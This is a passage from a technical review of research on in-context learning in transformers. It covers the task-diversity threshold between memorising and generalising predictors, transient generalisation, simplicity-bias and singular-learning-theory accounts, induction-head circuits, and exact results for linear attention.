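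The threshold also depends on the network and how it is trained. Weight decay is a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small. Increasing it over three orders of magnitude consistently lowered the threshold, but networks above the threshold then matched ridge regression less closely. Making the small transformer deeper or wider raised its threshold. Widening the 8-layer transformer had no visible effect, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that it already had enough capacity. These results fit the idea that memorising a long list of tasks is demanding and that some pressure towards simpler solutions discourages it. Later research has developed this idea into several competing explanations.

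### In what sense the test tasks are new

Raventós and colleagues describe the test tasks as "fundamentally new", and a prior that covers only the list of training vectors does give them probability zero. But the test vectors come from the same Gaussian as the training vectors, so they have similar lengths and point in the same range of directions. A list of 32,768 vectors is also enough to estimate that Gaussian closely. In each coordinate, the list's average is typically within about 0.006 of the true mean, and its variance within 1% of the true value. The training data therefore contain nearly everything needed to choose ridge regression with the right settings.

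The experiment does not cover vectors ten times as long as those in training, directions that the list leaves out, or nonlinear functions. The researchers hope that something similar helps language models with tasks unlike their training text, but they note that nobody knows how to divide a text corpus into tasks and count them.

Ridge regression is itself a Bayesian predictor, with the Gaussian as its prior, so whether the title's term "non-Bayesian" fits the behavior depends on which prior is meant.

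### Replications and an unsettled question

Other groups have reproduced the main pattern many times, although the numbers vary. Panwar and colleagues used the same dimension and noise, with lists of 2 to about a million vectors. Their fully trained networks agreed with dMMSE for lists of up to 64 vectors and with ridge regression for lists of 4,096 or more. For lists of 128 to 2,048, the networks matched ridge regression for a while during training and then lost much of that ability, which they called "forgetting".

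*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used a two-layer transformer and halved the noise variance to 0.125. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. These numbers are far below 2¹⁴, but they describe the networks after one length of training, whereas Raventós and colleagues defined their threshold by the effect of additional data. The two studies also used different architectures and training schedules.

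Carroll and colleagues added a test that did not assume the two predictors in advance. They recorded the forecasts of all their networks on the same 512 sequences throughout training and looked for the main directions in which the forecasts varied. The second direction corresponded to the difference between dMMSE and ridge regression. Networks trained on task lists of intermediate length followed paths that curved towards ridge regression on the way to dMMSE. The first two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, so they leave out much of what changed during training.

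The pattern also appears when predictive Monte Carlo is used to recover a network's implied posterior, instead of comparing its forecasts. Aswadi and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on lists of 1 to 65,536 regression vectors, using log loss instead of squared error. As the list grew, the recovered posterior moved from the memorising predictor's posterior towards the generalising predictor's, on prompts from both old and new tasks. With 32 vectors, it first approached the generalising posterior during training and later moved towards the memorising one. The threshold is therefore not just a result of using squared error or comparing average forecasts.

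The number of tasks may not be quite the right quantity to measure. Turnbull and Simon substantially delayed memorisation in transformers without changing the number of tasks, by making the statistics of the task list more like those of a Gaussian.

Researchers still disagree about whether networks above the threshold would keep generalising indefinitely. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same two kinds of behaviour in regression, in predicting draws from urns and in classification. But they dispute the claim that further training above the threshold only moves a network towards the generalising predictor. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks kept generalising through 100,000 steps and moved closer to both ridge regression and dMMSE, but they approached dMMSE faster.

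Both distances can shrink because a partly trained network makes errors that neither predictor makes. Suppose the two predictors are 1 unit apart and a network is 0.3 from ridge regression and 1.0 from dMMSE. If further training reduces these distances to 0.2 and 0.8, the network has moved closer to ridge regression, but its relative position has shifted towards dMMSE. Wurgaft and colleagues think it likely that such a network would eventually turn away from ridge regression, perhaps after a very long time. Their finding weakens the case that the change of direction reflects a permanent difference, but over the training lengths tested, networks on either side of the threshold still respond to extra data in opposite ways.

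The best evidence for a lasting boundary comes from another task family. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on lists of ten-state Markov chains and found signs of two thresholds in list length. Below the first, a network memorises the chains without ever learning the best general rule. Between the two, it learns the general rule but later abandons it. The time it spends generalising grows roughly as the inverse square of the list's distance from the second threshold. Extrapolating this trend, Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that the time becomes infinite at that threshold, so a network trained on a longer list would never return to memorising. Carroll and colleagues likewise saw no network above their threshold leave ridge regression, but could not determine whether the cause was limited capacity,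 too little training or something else.

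## Why training settles on a list of known tasks or on a general rule

A network trained on a fixed list of tasks can always lower its training loss by memorising the list. We therefore need to explain why networks trained on long lists learn a general rule instead, and why those trained on medium-length lists learn the rule first and then lose it.

The second pattern, transient generalisation, also occurs outside regression. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers to label items, with labelled examples in the prompt. The networks first learned to take the answer from the examples. After much longer training they relied on memorised labels, and they failed when a prompt paired items with labels in a new way. The "forgetting" that Panwar and colleagues saw in regression is the same pattern. Wurgaft and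 colleagues found it in regression, classification and a one-layer network that predicts draws from urns, so the cause is unlikely to be one kind of circuit.

Panwar and colleagues suggested a bias towards simple solutions, which could explain why models learn the general rule first but not, by itself, why they later switch to memorising tasks. Memorising gives a lower loss, which explains the switch but not why the general rule comes first. Several groups have therefore combined the two explanations, with a balance that shifts during training.

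### Weighing two predictors during training

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training itself as a kind of Bayesian inference with only two hypotheses, the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G. After N training steps on a list of D tasks, the network's forecast should be

forecast = w · M(prompt) + (1 − w) · G(prompt),

where w is the posterior probability of M given the training data. M and G are already Bayesian averages over tasks, so this is an average of averages, and the model is hierarchical in that sense.

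Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of M against G into evidence from the data and a preference that was there before any data.

Each training sequence shifts the log-odds towards M by G's log loss on that sequence minus M's. Let ΔL(D) be the average of this difference over the training tasks. If every sequence counted in full, the total evidence for M would be the number of sequences times ΔL(D). But gradient descent gets much less than this from its data. Wurgaft and colleagues start from the common observation that a network's loss approaches its final value as a power law, so that the excess after N steps is proportional to 1/N^α. The sum of that excess over N steps is proportional to N^(1−α), and they use γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant, as the effective amount of data.

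For the prior they assume that training favours simple predictors. The Kolmogorov complexity K(Q) of a predictor Q is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and they set the prior probability of Q proportional to 2^(−K(Q)^β). The exponent β allows for the difference between what is short as a program and what is easy for a transformer. Together the two parts give

log-odds of M against G = γN^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

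The last term is shorthand for ln 2 × [K(M)^β − K(G)^β]. It grows as the list gets longer, because a program for M has to contain every task on the list, while a program for G is a few lines long whatever D is. The weight is the log-odds converted to a probability, w = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

As an invented example, let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and suppose that memorising saves 0.02 nats per sequence and has a complexity penalty of 4. After 10,000 steps the evidence is 100 × 0.02 = 2, so the log-odds are −2 and M has a weight of 12%. After 40,000 steps the evidence equals the penalty and the weights are equal. After 160,000 steps M has a weight of 98%, so the network has shifted from mostly generalising to mostly memorising.

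The point of even weights is the predicted time at which generalisation is lost:

N* = [ ΔK(D)^β / (γ ΔL(D)) ]^(1/(1−α)).

Lengthening the list raises the numerator and tends to lower the denominator, since the two predictors give more similar forecasts when the list is long. If a longer list raised the penalty in the example from 4 to 6 and halved the saving to 0.01, N* would rise from 40,000 steps to 360,000. With enough tasks, N* exceeds the length of any practical training run, so the formula gives a soft task-diversity threshold.

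### How good the fit is

Only α, β and γ are free parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues computed ΔL(D) by running the two exact predictors on training sequences. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so they estimated it for each predictor by compressing its code and any list of tasks it needs. They used four standard compression programs and took the smallest result.

They trained eleven networks on lists of 4 to 4,096 tasks and recorded each network's forecasts throughout training, which gave a map of behaviour over training time and list length. They fitted the three numbers to 80% of the points on the map and kept the rest for testing. They repeated this for 72 maps, varying the kind of task, the number of dimensions, the length of the prompt and the width of the network. In regression, the formula's forecasts matched the networks' with a mean R² of 0.97. The mean rank correlation for urns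 was also 0.97, and the mean agreement in classification was 0.92.

All three parameters matter. Without α, the formula predicts that networks memorise much faster than they do, and without β it penalises complexity too heavily. Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorised more, and the fitted β fell roughly exponentially with width, which fits the idea that larger networks can memorise a list more easily.

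This is an impressive match for three numbers, but it covers only prompts from the training tasks. The formula also doesn't apply at the start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor. Most points on a map lie close to one predictor or the other, so much of the fit comes from putting a single boundary in the right place. In three of the classification settings that boundary was wrong at first, and Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the code size of G by five to correct it.

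The predicted time N* is a harder test. It should grow more than proportionally with the length of the list, and for urns it did. With 512 urns, it took up to 10 million training steps to see generalisation fade, compared with 100,000 for lists of up to 128. But for the two longest lists, the times departed from the prediction because the networks approached memorising more slowly than the formula allows.

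Raventós and colleagues found a seemingly different result in regression, where the turning point grew only roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. However, they measured when a network comes closest to ridge regression, while N* is when it is halfway between the two predictors.

### Complexity measured in the weights

Carroll and colleagues reach a similar trade-off from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the parameters give the same function. Here the Bayesian posterior is over the network's weights. A solution gets a larger share of the posterior when it fits the data better and when it fills a larger region of weight space, meaning that many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

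The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this. It works like a count of the parameters that a solution really uses, so a low λ means a simple solution. For a region around a solution u and n samples, Watanabe's formula is

−log(weight of the region) ≈ n · loss(u) + λ(u) · log n.

For ridge regression against dMMSE, the memorising predictor in regression, it follows that

log-odds of dMMSE ≈ n · (loss saved by dMMSE) − (λ of dMMSE − λ of ridge) · log n.

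The evidence for a more accurate solution grows in proportion to the number of samples n, while the penalty grows only as log n, so the posterior eventually favours the more accurate solution. If dMMSE's loss were 0.001 nats per sample lower than ridge regression's and its λ were higher by 20, the posterior would favour ridge regression up to about 250,000 samples and dMMSE beyond that.

Carroll and colleagues expect this to produce three kinds of behaviour, depending on the length of the list. With a very short list, dMMSE is simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so training goes straight to it. With a list of middling length, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, so training reaches ridge regression first and switches to dMMSE later. With a long list, dMMSE is only slightly more accurate and much more complex, so the switch may come too late to observe.

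They then estimated λ in trained networks by sampling nearby weights and averaging the rise in loss. For networks that ended near dMMSE, λ rose with the length of the list and passed the value for ridge regression around the length at which transient generalisation began, which supports the account. But the estimates stopped rising above 32 tasks. Carroll and colleagues had not expected this, and it may mean that those networks only approximate dMMSE. In the third case, λ for dMMSE could not be estimated, because no network trained on a long list ever reached dMMSE.

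The estimates of λ during training are also mixed. For some lists, λ jumped at about the step where the network began to depart from ridge regression, as expected if it was moving to a more complex solution. For somewhat longer lists, λ did not clearly jump.

Neither theory derives the trade-off from gradient descent. Wurgaft and colleagues assume a simplicity bias and a power law, then fit their strengths. Carroll and colleagues use a theorem about Bayesian posteriors and suppose that ordinary training behaves roughly the same way. The two penalties also differ, since one stays constant during training and the other grows slowly. The first formula's success is therefore stronger evidence for a trade-off of this general shape than for the formula's exact terms.

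### Simplicity within a prompt is a separate matter

Other work concerns the rule that a network infers from a single prompt. In *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) point out that next-token loss also measures compression. Suppose a sender transmits a sequence one token at a time, using a code based on the forecast from the tokens already sent. The number of bits needed for each token is minus the base-2 logarithm of its forecast probability. The total, called the prequential code length, equals the sum of the next-token log losses. When a rule takes many examples to infer, forecasts stay poor for longer and the sequence takes more bits to send, so training on this loss favors simple rules that fit.

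To isolate the effect, a second transformer was trained to reproduce labels already in its prompt. With long prompts, the two networks predicted new points equally well. With short prompts, the second network overfitted. Given 15 noisy points from a straight line or a cubic, it fitted a needlessly wiggly curve.

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, find a similar preference in transformers trained on Markov chains and regression tasks of mixed complexity. When a prompt fits both a simple and a more complex kind of task, the networks infer the simple one. They explain this by Bayes' rule alone. For example, a sequence of coin tosses might have 20 transitions, with heads and tails each following heads five times and tails five times. It could come from a coin with a single unknown bias, or from a process with two, one for tosses after heads and one for tosses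 after tails. The two-bias hypothesis can express everything the single-bias one can, but it spreads its probability over many more possible sequences. With uniform priors, the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of the single bias. With ten times as many transitions in the same proportions, they are nearly 6 to 1.

This kind of simplicity doesn't explain why a network would learn the general rule first. On training tasks, the memorising predictor has the lowest next-token loss and therefore the shortest code. The general rule gives a shorter total code only if the length of the learner's description is counted, as it is in Elmoznino and colleagues' full bound on the length of the data. Next-token training has no explicit term for that length, so the other accounts have to assume a bias towards simple predictors.

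Nor does the compression argument promise success on unfamiliar tasks, since it concerns code length averaged over the tasks in training. Elmoznino and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from 2023, examples from the code-breaking game Mastermind. It predicted the next response less well than a baseline that only counted how often each response had occurred. A small transformer trained on Mastermind did far better. (This says little about newer models.)

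### Two circuits for the same prompt

The accounts so far treat M and G as abstract functions. Gibson and colleagues looked for the mechanisms that implement them in two-layer transformers trained on fixed lists of ten-state Markov chains. They built on the work of Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), who found in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* that such networks pass through four strategies. The strategies differ in whether the network uses stored chains and whether it uses single states or neighbouring pairs of states from the prompt.

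| Strategy | What it uses from the prompt | Forecast of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| General rule, single states | How often each state occurred | The same frequencies |
| General rule, pairs | What followed earlier occurrences of the current state | The frequencies of those followers |
| Memorising, single states | State frequencies, to identify the chain | The stored transitions of that chain |
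| Memorising, pairs | Pair frequencies, to identify the chain | The stored transitions of that chain |

The best memorising strategy and the best general rule both use pairs of states. All the networks begin with the general rule for single states. If the list of known tasks is short, they then memorise, using single states at first and gradually shifting to pairs. If the list is long enough, they switch abruptly to the general rule for pairs. On lists of intermediate length, they make the same switch but later gradually shift to memorising.

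To trace the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the forecasts changed. The general rule for pairs turned out to depend on an induction head, a circuit that spans both attention layers:

1. At every position, the first layer stores a copy of the preceding state.
2. The second layer finds the positions whose stored state matches the current one, and averages the states at those positions.

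If the current state is A, this gives the frequencies of the states that have followed A so far. Feder and Urbanke had proposed essentially the same counting mechanism for their own networks without examining the networks' internals. The mechanism uses nothing specific to the training chains, so it works equally well on new ones.

Memorising uses the same layers in another way. The first layer again brings neighbouring states together, and its feed-forward block encodes each pair as a list of numbers. The second attention layer does no matching and simply averages these codes over the whole prompt. The last feed-forward block turns the average, along with the current state, into a forecast. In symbols,

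φ = average of λ(previous state, state) over the prompt, and forecast = ψ(current state, φ),

where λ is the encoder, ψ is the decoder and φ is called the task vector. The encoder has to treat each pair as a unit. The sequences ABABAB… and AABBAABB… contain A and B equally often, and an average of separate contributions from the two members of each pair could not tell them apart.

The best evidence for this reading is an intervention by Gibson and colleagues. They took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another, and the network then forecast according to the first chain's transitions. They also trained simple decoders on the task vectors and found that the vectors encode the posterior over the training chains rather than the pair frequencies themselves. At least in these small networks, then, the forecast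 depends on an internal quantity close to a Bayesian posterior over the list, which matching forecasts alone could not have established.

### A race and a storage limit

The induction head forms suddenly because neither of its two halves helps much without the other. One half copies the previous state, and the other, in the second layer, matches on those copies. In a simplified model with eight parameters besides its position biases, Gibson and colleagues show that two weak statistical effects still push training towards forming the head. For example, the state two steps back is slightly more likely than average to come next, which slightly favours attending to the previous position. Progress is slow until both halves are partly in place, and then very fast. The time this takes depends on the length of the sequences but hardly on the number of chains, whereas memorising takes longer the more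 chains there are.

The two circuits therefore compete during training. While both are forming, the network's forecast is roughly a mixture of theirs. Training gives more weight to the circuit that forecasts better, and the circuit with more weight also receives a stronger training signal. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit prevails, even if the other would eventually have forecast better. This competition sets the lower of the two thresholds, at about 94 chains, below which memorising usually prevails and the induction head never forms.

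Gibson and colleagues tested this by changing how quickly the network learned each solution. Slowing only the parameters behind the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, without changing what the network could compute. Speeding up memorisation by giving the last feed-forward block the identity of the chain in use raised the threshold about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks on 94 chains with different random seeds. Most either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

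The upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to be a matter of storage. Between the two thresholds, a network generalises until memorising overtakes it. The researchers timed this period from the appearance of the induction head until the training loss fell below that of the general rule, which is impossible without some memorising. The period grew roughly as

1 / (7,000 − number of chains)².

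On this power law, going from 3,500 chains to 6,300 would make this time 25 times as long, and going to 6,930 would make it 2,500 times as long. The threshold is where the formula diverges. Nobody has observed it directly, and the power law is so steep that getting close enough to do so would take an impractical amount of training. A second estimate gives some support. The share of chains that networks memorised fell steadily as the lists got longer, and a straight line through those results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

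To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a network with only the encoder, the averaging step and the decoder. The number of chains it could usefully memorise grew about exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to a size of around 100 numbers. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the number of chains tenfold, while a deeper encoder made almost no difference. So identifying the chain seems fairly easy, and the hard part is producing the right transition probabilities once it is known.

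The same stripped-down network could also generalise without an induction head if it had a task vector of at least about 100 numbers and trained on enough chains. A table of transitions between ten states has 100 entries, so a vector of that size can hold the statistics of any chain. With few chains, the network still memorised even with a vector this large, so the same circuit can support either memorising or generalising.

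### Does generalisation last?

Wurgaft and colleagues' regression networks approached dMMSE faster than they approached ridge regression, and they regard this as refuting the lasting threshold that Raventós and colleagues described. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, generalisation cannot be permanent if memorising lowers the loss at all, because the evidence for memorising keeps growing while the penalty against it stays fixed. In the urn task, even networks trained on long lists moved slowly towards memorising, following the S-shaped curve that the formula predicts.

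Networks do drift toward the memorising predictor, but they may not reach it. With a constant learning rate, many levelled off before they got there, which the formula does not predict. Lowering the learning rate during training brought them closer to the predicted path, though not reliably. In regression, it worked with a learning-rate warmup of 500 steps but not with one of 5,000. Because the results are so sensitive to the learning-rate schedule, it is hard to be confident about what a network would do after a hundred times more training.

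Gibson and colleagues offer a reason why a network might keep using a general rule instead of switching to a list of known tasks. If the network can't represent the predictor based on the list, training can't settle on it, however low its loss would be. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula has no such cut-off, only a penalty that rises with the length of the list.

Carroll and colleagues list a lack of room to store the training tasks as one of several possible reasons their networks stayed with ridge regression, and do not choose among them. By a rough count, this seems a better explanation for the Markov chains than for regression. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so storing 7,000 chains takes 630,000 numbers. A two-layer transformer of conventional proportions with 64 numbers per token, the size Gibson and colleagues used, has about 100,000 weights. Carroll and colleagues' networks had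 2.65 million weights, yet stayed with ridge regression from 362 vectors up, which is fewer than 3,000 numbers. Storing a list isn't the same as computing with it, and their smaller networks did stay with ridge regression from slightly fewer vectors. But lack of room seems an unlikely explanation when the list is that short.

Their other candidate explanations are too little training and a loss of flexibility. Too little training is not obviously right either, because networks near the threshold came closest to ridge regression well before the end of their runs. As for flexibility, λ fell in all the networks late in training, at about the stage when those near the threshold would have had to turn towards dMMSE. Earlier research found that many weights in a similar transformer collapsed towards zero during such a fall, which could make further change difficult. If so, generalisation would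 last because the network had become hard to change, and a different learning-rate schedule might undo it.

The three positions conflict less than they seem to. Permanent generalisation is very plausible in a network too small to hold its list of tasks. Nobody has yet shown that generalisation is permanent in a network large enough to hold the list, and the slow drift found by Wurgaft and colleagues is a reason to doubt it. Enlarging a network while keeping the list fixed would help to distinguish a storage limit from one set by rigid weights, because the larger size should change the first but not necessarily the second. Raventós and colleagues widened their 8-layer transformer and saw no change in its threshold, which is weak evidence against storage as the explanation in that case.

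### Bayesian under which prior?

Raventós and colleagues called the general rule "non-Bayesian" because it is not the optimal predictor for the list of training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the rule is Bayes-optimal for the wider distribution. They add that learning it can also be rational at the level of training if the learner is biased towards simple predictors. The disagreement is about whether their description explains the behaviour, which nobody disputes.

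In Carroll and colleagues' theory, a Bayesian learner with enough data must end up with dMMSE if its weights can express it. A network that could express dMMSE but stayed with ridge regression forever would then be an example of "non-Bayesian pre-training". One way to test the simplicity account is therefore to check whether generalisation in large networks is permanent, which would count against it.

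Elmoznino and colleagues have a more basic objection. If a network generalises to a new task, one can always say that its implicit prior must have had the right structure, and if it fails, that the prior lacked it. They call such explanations "just-so stories". To explain the regression results, they suggest that the network lacked the capacity for a complicated prior and learned a simpler, broader one. This explanation is open to the same objection until someone measures the network's capacity, as Gibson and colleagues tried to do for Markov chains.

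A plain simplicity prior also gives the wrong answer for regression. The list of 32,768 vectors, each with eight numbers stored at 32 bits, takes up about 8.4 million bits. On a training sequence of 16 examples, the memorising predictor's regret under log loss is at most 15 bits, while that of the Bayesian predictor with a Gaussian prior averages about 22. Memorising therefore saves at least 7 bits per sequence, and the total saving exceeds the size of the list after about 1.2 million sequences. The networks trained on at least 128 million, so an ideal Bayesian learner whose prior depended on program length would have memorised the list within the first 1% of training.

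Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that networks use their data inefficiently. They state this openly, concluding that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian given both a simplicity bias and this inefficiency. In the regression case, the inefficiency explains most of the outcome. It is a property of gradient descent, and the outcome counts as rational only if we treat the inefficiency as a constraint on the learner rather than a mistake.

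The claim becomes testable once the prior is fixed before the behaviour is known. Wurgaft and colleagues partly do this by estimating complexity through compression and checking the formula on conditions they held back. The correction by a factor of five makes the claim harder to test. A stricter test would apply the fitted values to new cases. For example, the researchers found a regular relation between β and the width of a network, so they could predict when a much wider network will stop generalising before training it.

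In the formula, the weight on M depends on the amount of training and the length of the list, but not on the prompt. A full Bayesian average would update that weight using the prompt as well. If M and G started with equal weights, a few examples from a vector far from everything on the list would move nearly all the weight to G. Comparing a half-trained network's forecasts on such new tasks with those of both versions would also show whether it computes a full Bayesian average or mixes the two answers in fixed proportions.

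Finally, if the simplicity account is right, a change that affects neither the loss nor the complexity of the two predictors should not affect which one a network learns. The experiments on Markov chains are hard to reconcile with this, since slowing one circuit doubled the lower threshold and different random seeds led to different strategies on the same data. The result can still be called Bayesian if the prior depends on the whole training procedure, including learning speeds, as it does in the formal derivation by Wurgaft and colleagues. But if the prior depends on every detail of training, no training outcome can show that it is wrong.

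## Linear attention as a case that can be solved exactly

The predictors that a transformer's weights can express partly explain why it learns a general rule, but they are hard to determine for a full transformer. For one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, the best weights for regression have a short formula, which we can use to work out which new tasks the model can learn from a prompt.

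Ordinary attention scores each earlier position by its similarity to the current one, then passes the scores through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and rescales them to add up to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores. Given n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a new input x, and with a few parameters fixed at zero, its prediction is

xᵀΓb, where b = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

The model learns the matrix Γ in training and uses the examples only through the vector b. It estimates the task vector w as Γb. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that b is also the direction of the first gradient descent step on the same examples, starting from zero. Ridge regression also corrects for how the inputs in each prompt are spread. Linear attention uses the same Γ for every prompt, so it is less accurate than ridge regression on short prompts.

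### The best weights

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, the output noise has variance σ², and the training tasks have second-moment matrix C, the average of wwᵀ. The new input is independent of the examples, so the expected squared error is the average of ‖w − Γb‖², plus σ². Minimising it is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

Γ = E[wbᵀ] · E[bbᵀ]⁻¹.

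For a given task, b averages to w, so the first factor is C. The second is an average over pairs of examples. A pair of different examples contributes wwᵀ on average. An example paired with itself contributes y²xxᵀ, which for Gaussian inputs averages 2wwᵀ + (‖w‖² + σ²)I. Of the n² pairs, n are of the second kind, so E[bbᵀ] = (1 + 1/n)C + ((tr C + σ²)/n)I, where tr C is the average squared length of a task vector. Therefore

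Γ = C [ (1 + 1/n)C + ((tr C + σ²)/n) I ]⁻¹.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu et al., 2026) writes the best weights as [ ((n+1)/n)I + ((tr C + σ²)/n)C⁻¹ ]⁻¹. The two expressions are equal whenever C has an inverse. When it doesn't, the paper adds a small multiple of the identity to C and takes the limit as that multiple goes to zero, which gives the same answer.

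Along a principal direction of C in which the training tasks have mean square c, Γ multiplies b by

γ = nc / [ (n + 1)c + tr C + σ² ].

If c is positive, γ approaches 1 as prompts get longer, and the model recovers that part of the task. If no training task has a component in the direction, c and γ are zero for every n. The vector b still has a component there, because the contributions of a finite number of random inputs don't cancel exactly. But during training that component was always sampling noise, so it was best to ignore it.

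### Two dimensions

Let the training tasks be w = (w₁, 0), with w₁ drawn from a standard Gaussian, and let σ² be 0.25. Then C has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. With 16 examples, Γ multiplies the first component of b by 0.88 and the second by 0. If the true task is (0, 1), the output depends only on the second input component, but the model's estimate of that component's weight is exactly zero regardless of the number of examples.

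If half the training tasks lie on the first axis and half on the second, C becomes half the identity matrix and Γ scales every direction equally. The table gives the expected squared error beyond the noise for models trained and tested with the same number of examples.

| Training tasks | Examples | Test task (1, 0) | Test task (0, 1) | Test task (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis only | 16 | 0.12 | 1.06 | 0.59 |
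| First axis only | 1,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Either axis | 16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Either axis | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The last column shows that the model trained on both axes does as well on the diagonal as on the axes, although no training task lay on the diagonal. A Bayesian predictor with the same training prior does much worse on the diagonal than on the axes. After 16 examples, its error on a task from one of the axes is only about 0.02. On the diagonal task, it nearly always settles on one axis once the prompt is long, and an error of about 0.5 remains.

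The linear attention model departs from the Bayes-optimal predictor and implements a more general rule because Γ depends on the training tasks only through C, and no choice of Γ can express "one axis or the other". This explanation requires neither a bias towards simplicity nor slow training. When all the training tasks lie on a single axis, the model is confined to that axis, just as the Bayesian predictor is.

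### A finite list of tasks

The same formula applies to a list of k training tasks, with C the average of wwᵀ over the list. If k is smaller than d, the listed vectors span at most k dimensions, and Γ is zero in the others. On average, a new Gaussian vector has a fraction 1 − k/d of its squared length in those other dimensions. With four tasks in eight dimensions, the model can never recover about half the squared length of a typical new task vector.

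Eight tasks in general position span all eight dimensions, but some directions may be barely represented. Suppose tr C is 8, σ² is 0.25 and one direction has c = 0.01. With 16 examples in the prompt, γ is about 0.02 in that direction, compared with 0.63 in a direction with c = 1. Raising γ to one half in the weak direction takes more than 800 examples. As the number of pretraining tasks grows, C approaches the identity and no direction remains weakly represented. With 800 tasks in eight dimensions, the values of c lie roughly between 0.8 and 1.2.

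Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, work out what happens when the training data are finite too. Their model has one extra input, based on the average squared output, and they fit it to a fixed set of training sequences. They let the dimension go to infinity and ask how fast everything else must grow for the result to stay interesting:

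- The number of examples in a prompt grows in proportion to d, because a task vector has d unknowns.
- The number of training tasks also grows in proportion to d, which is what it takes to estimate the matrix C.
- The number of training sequences grows in proportion to d², because Γ has about d² entries.

In this limit they obtain formulas for the error on training tasks and on new ones. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations with d = 100 agree closely with the formulas.

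They measure generalisation by the gap between the two errors, which is zero for ridge regression. With long prompts, abundant training sequences and noise-free outputs, the gap for linear attention is 1 − k/d when the number of tasks k is below the dimension d, and zero otherwise. The quantity 1 − k/d is the share of a new task that falls outside the span of the list, so the rank of C explains the whole transition. With shorter prompts the change is gradual, and the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to d/k. The memorising predictor dMMSE needs a number of tasks exponential in d to shrink its gap similarly.

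Lu and colleagues offer this as a theoretical account of the task-diversity threshold in full transformers, which also grew roughly in proportion to the dimension. The two transitions probably have little else in common. In eight dimensions, the linear model's transition comes at 8 tasks, while the eight-layer transformer's threshold was above 16,000. The transformer could represent dMMSE and moved away from it only above its threshold, whereas linear attention cannot represent dMMSE. Below its transition, linear attention "memorises" the span of the pretraining task vectors, not the vectors themselves.

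More training data can increase the error on a new task. With unlimited tasks, very long prompts and N training sequences, the error is 1 − τ + σ²/(1 − τ) for τ below 1 and σ²τ/(τ − 1) for τ above 1, where τ = N/d² and outputs have variance 1 before noise. With σ² = 0.01, the error is 0.20 at τ = 0.9, 1.01 at τ = 0.99 and 0.02 at τ = 2. It peaks where the number of sequences equals the number of weights, because the model can then only just fit the noise. Lu and colleagues don't expect this pattern, known as double descent, in language models, which rarely see the same data twice.

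### Tasks confined to a subspace

Real tasks tend to share structure. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) draws all the training vectors from an r-dimensional subspace. It finds that the trained model computes b and projects it onto that subspace, with two kinds of random error added.

In the limit of long prompts and plentiful noise-free data, the rank argument again fully determines the loss. With k training tasks and k < r, the model misses a share 1 − k/r of a new task from the subspace and 1 − k/d of one drawn from the full space. The subspace loss reaches zero at k = r, where there is a sharp transition, while the full-space loss never falls below 1 − r/d, however many training tasks are added. With r = 25 and d = 100, 25 training tasks are enough for the subspace, but the model still misses three quarters of a typical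 task drawn from the full space. Raising r to 50 reduces this to half of the task, but requires twice as many training tasks, and prompts about twice as long for the same accuracy within the subspace.

When the training set is finite, Γ isn't exactly zero in the missing directions. Noise in the training outputs leaves small random entries there, so the answer to a prompt from outside the subspace is partly random as well as incomplete. The random error grows with the length of the training prompts, and in Takanami and colleagues' calculations it comes to dominate the total error on tasks from the full space.

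They also trained the model on the exact task vector in place of the noisy b. Although this data was cleaner, the error on new tasks from the subspace stopped improving. This follows from the formula for Γ. As n goes to infinity, the term (tr C + σ²)/n vanishes, and the loss no longer depends on Γ in directions the training tasks never use. Those entries keep their random starting values, which add error when a real prompt has a noisy b. The model learns to ignore unused directions because of the sampling noise in finite prompts.

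Kwon and colleagues generalise the two-axis example. Their training tasks come from several separate subspaces, and they prove that with long enough prompts the best linear-attention model learns any task in the combined span, including tasks where the training distribution has zero density. If the test tasks come from a q-dimensional subspace tilted out of that span by an angle θ, an error of q·sin²θ remains on top of the noise. With q = 10 and a tilt of 30 degrees, this error is 2.5, compared with a maximum of 10 at 90 degrees.

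### Nonlinear targets and the course of training

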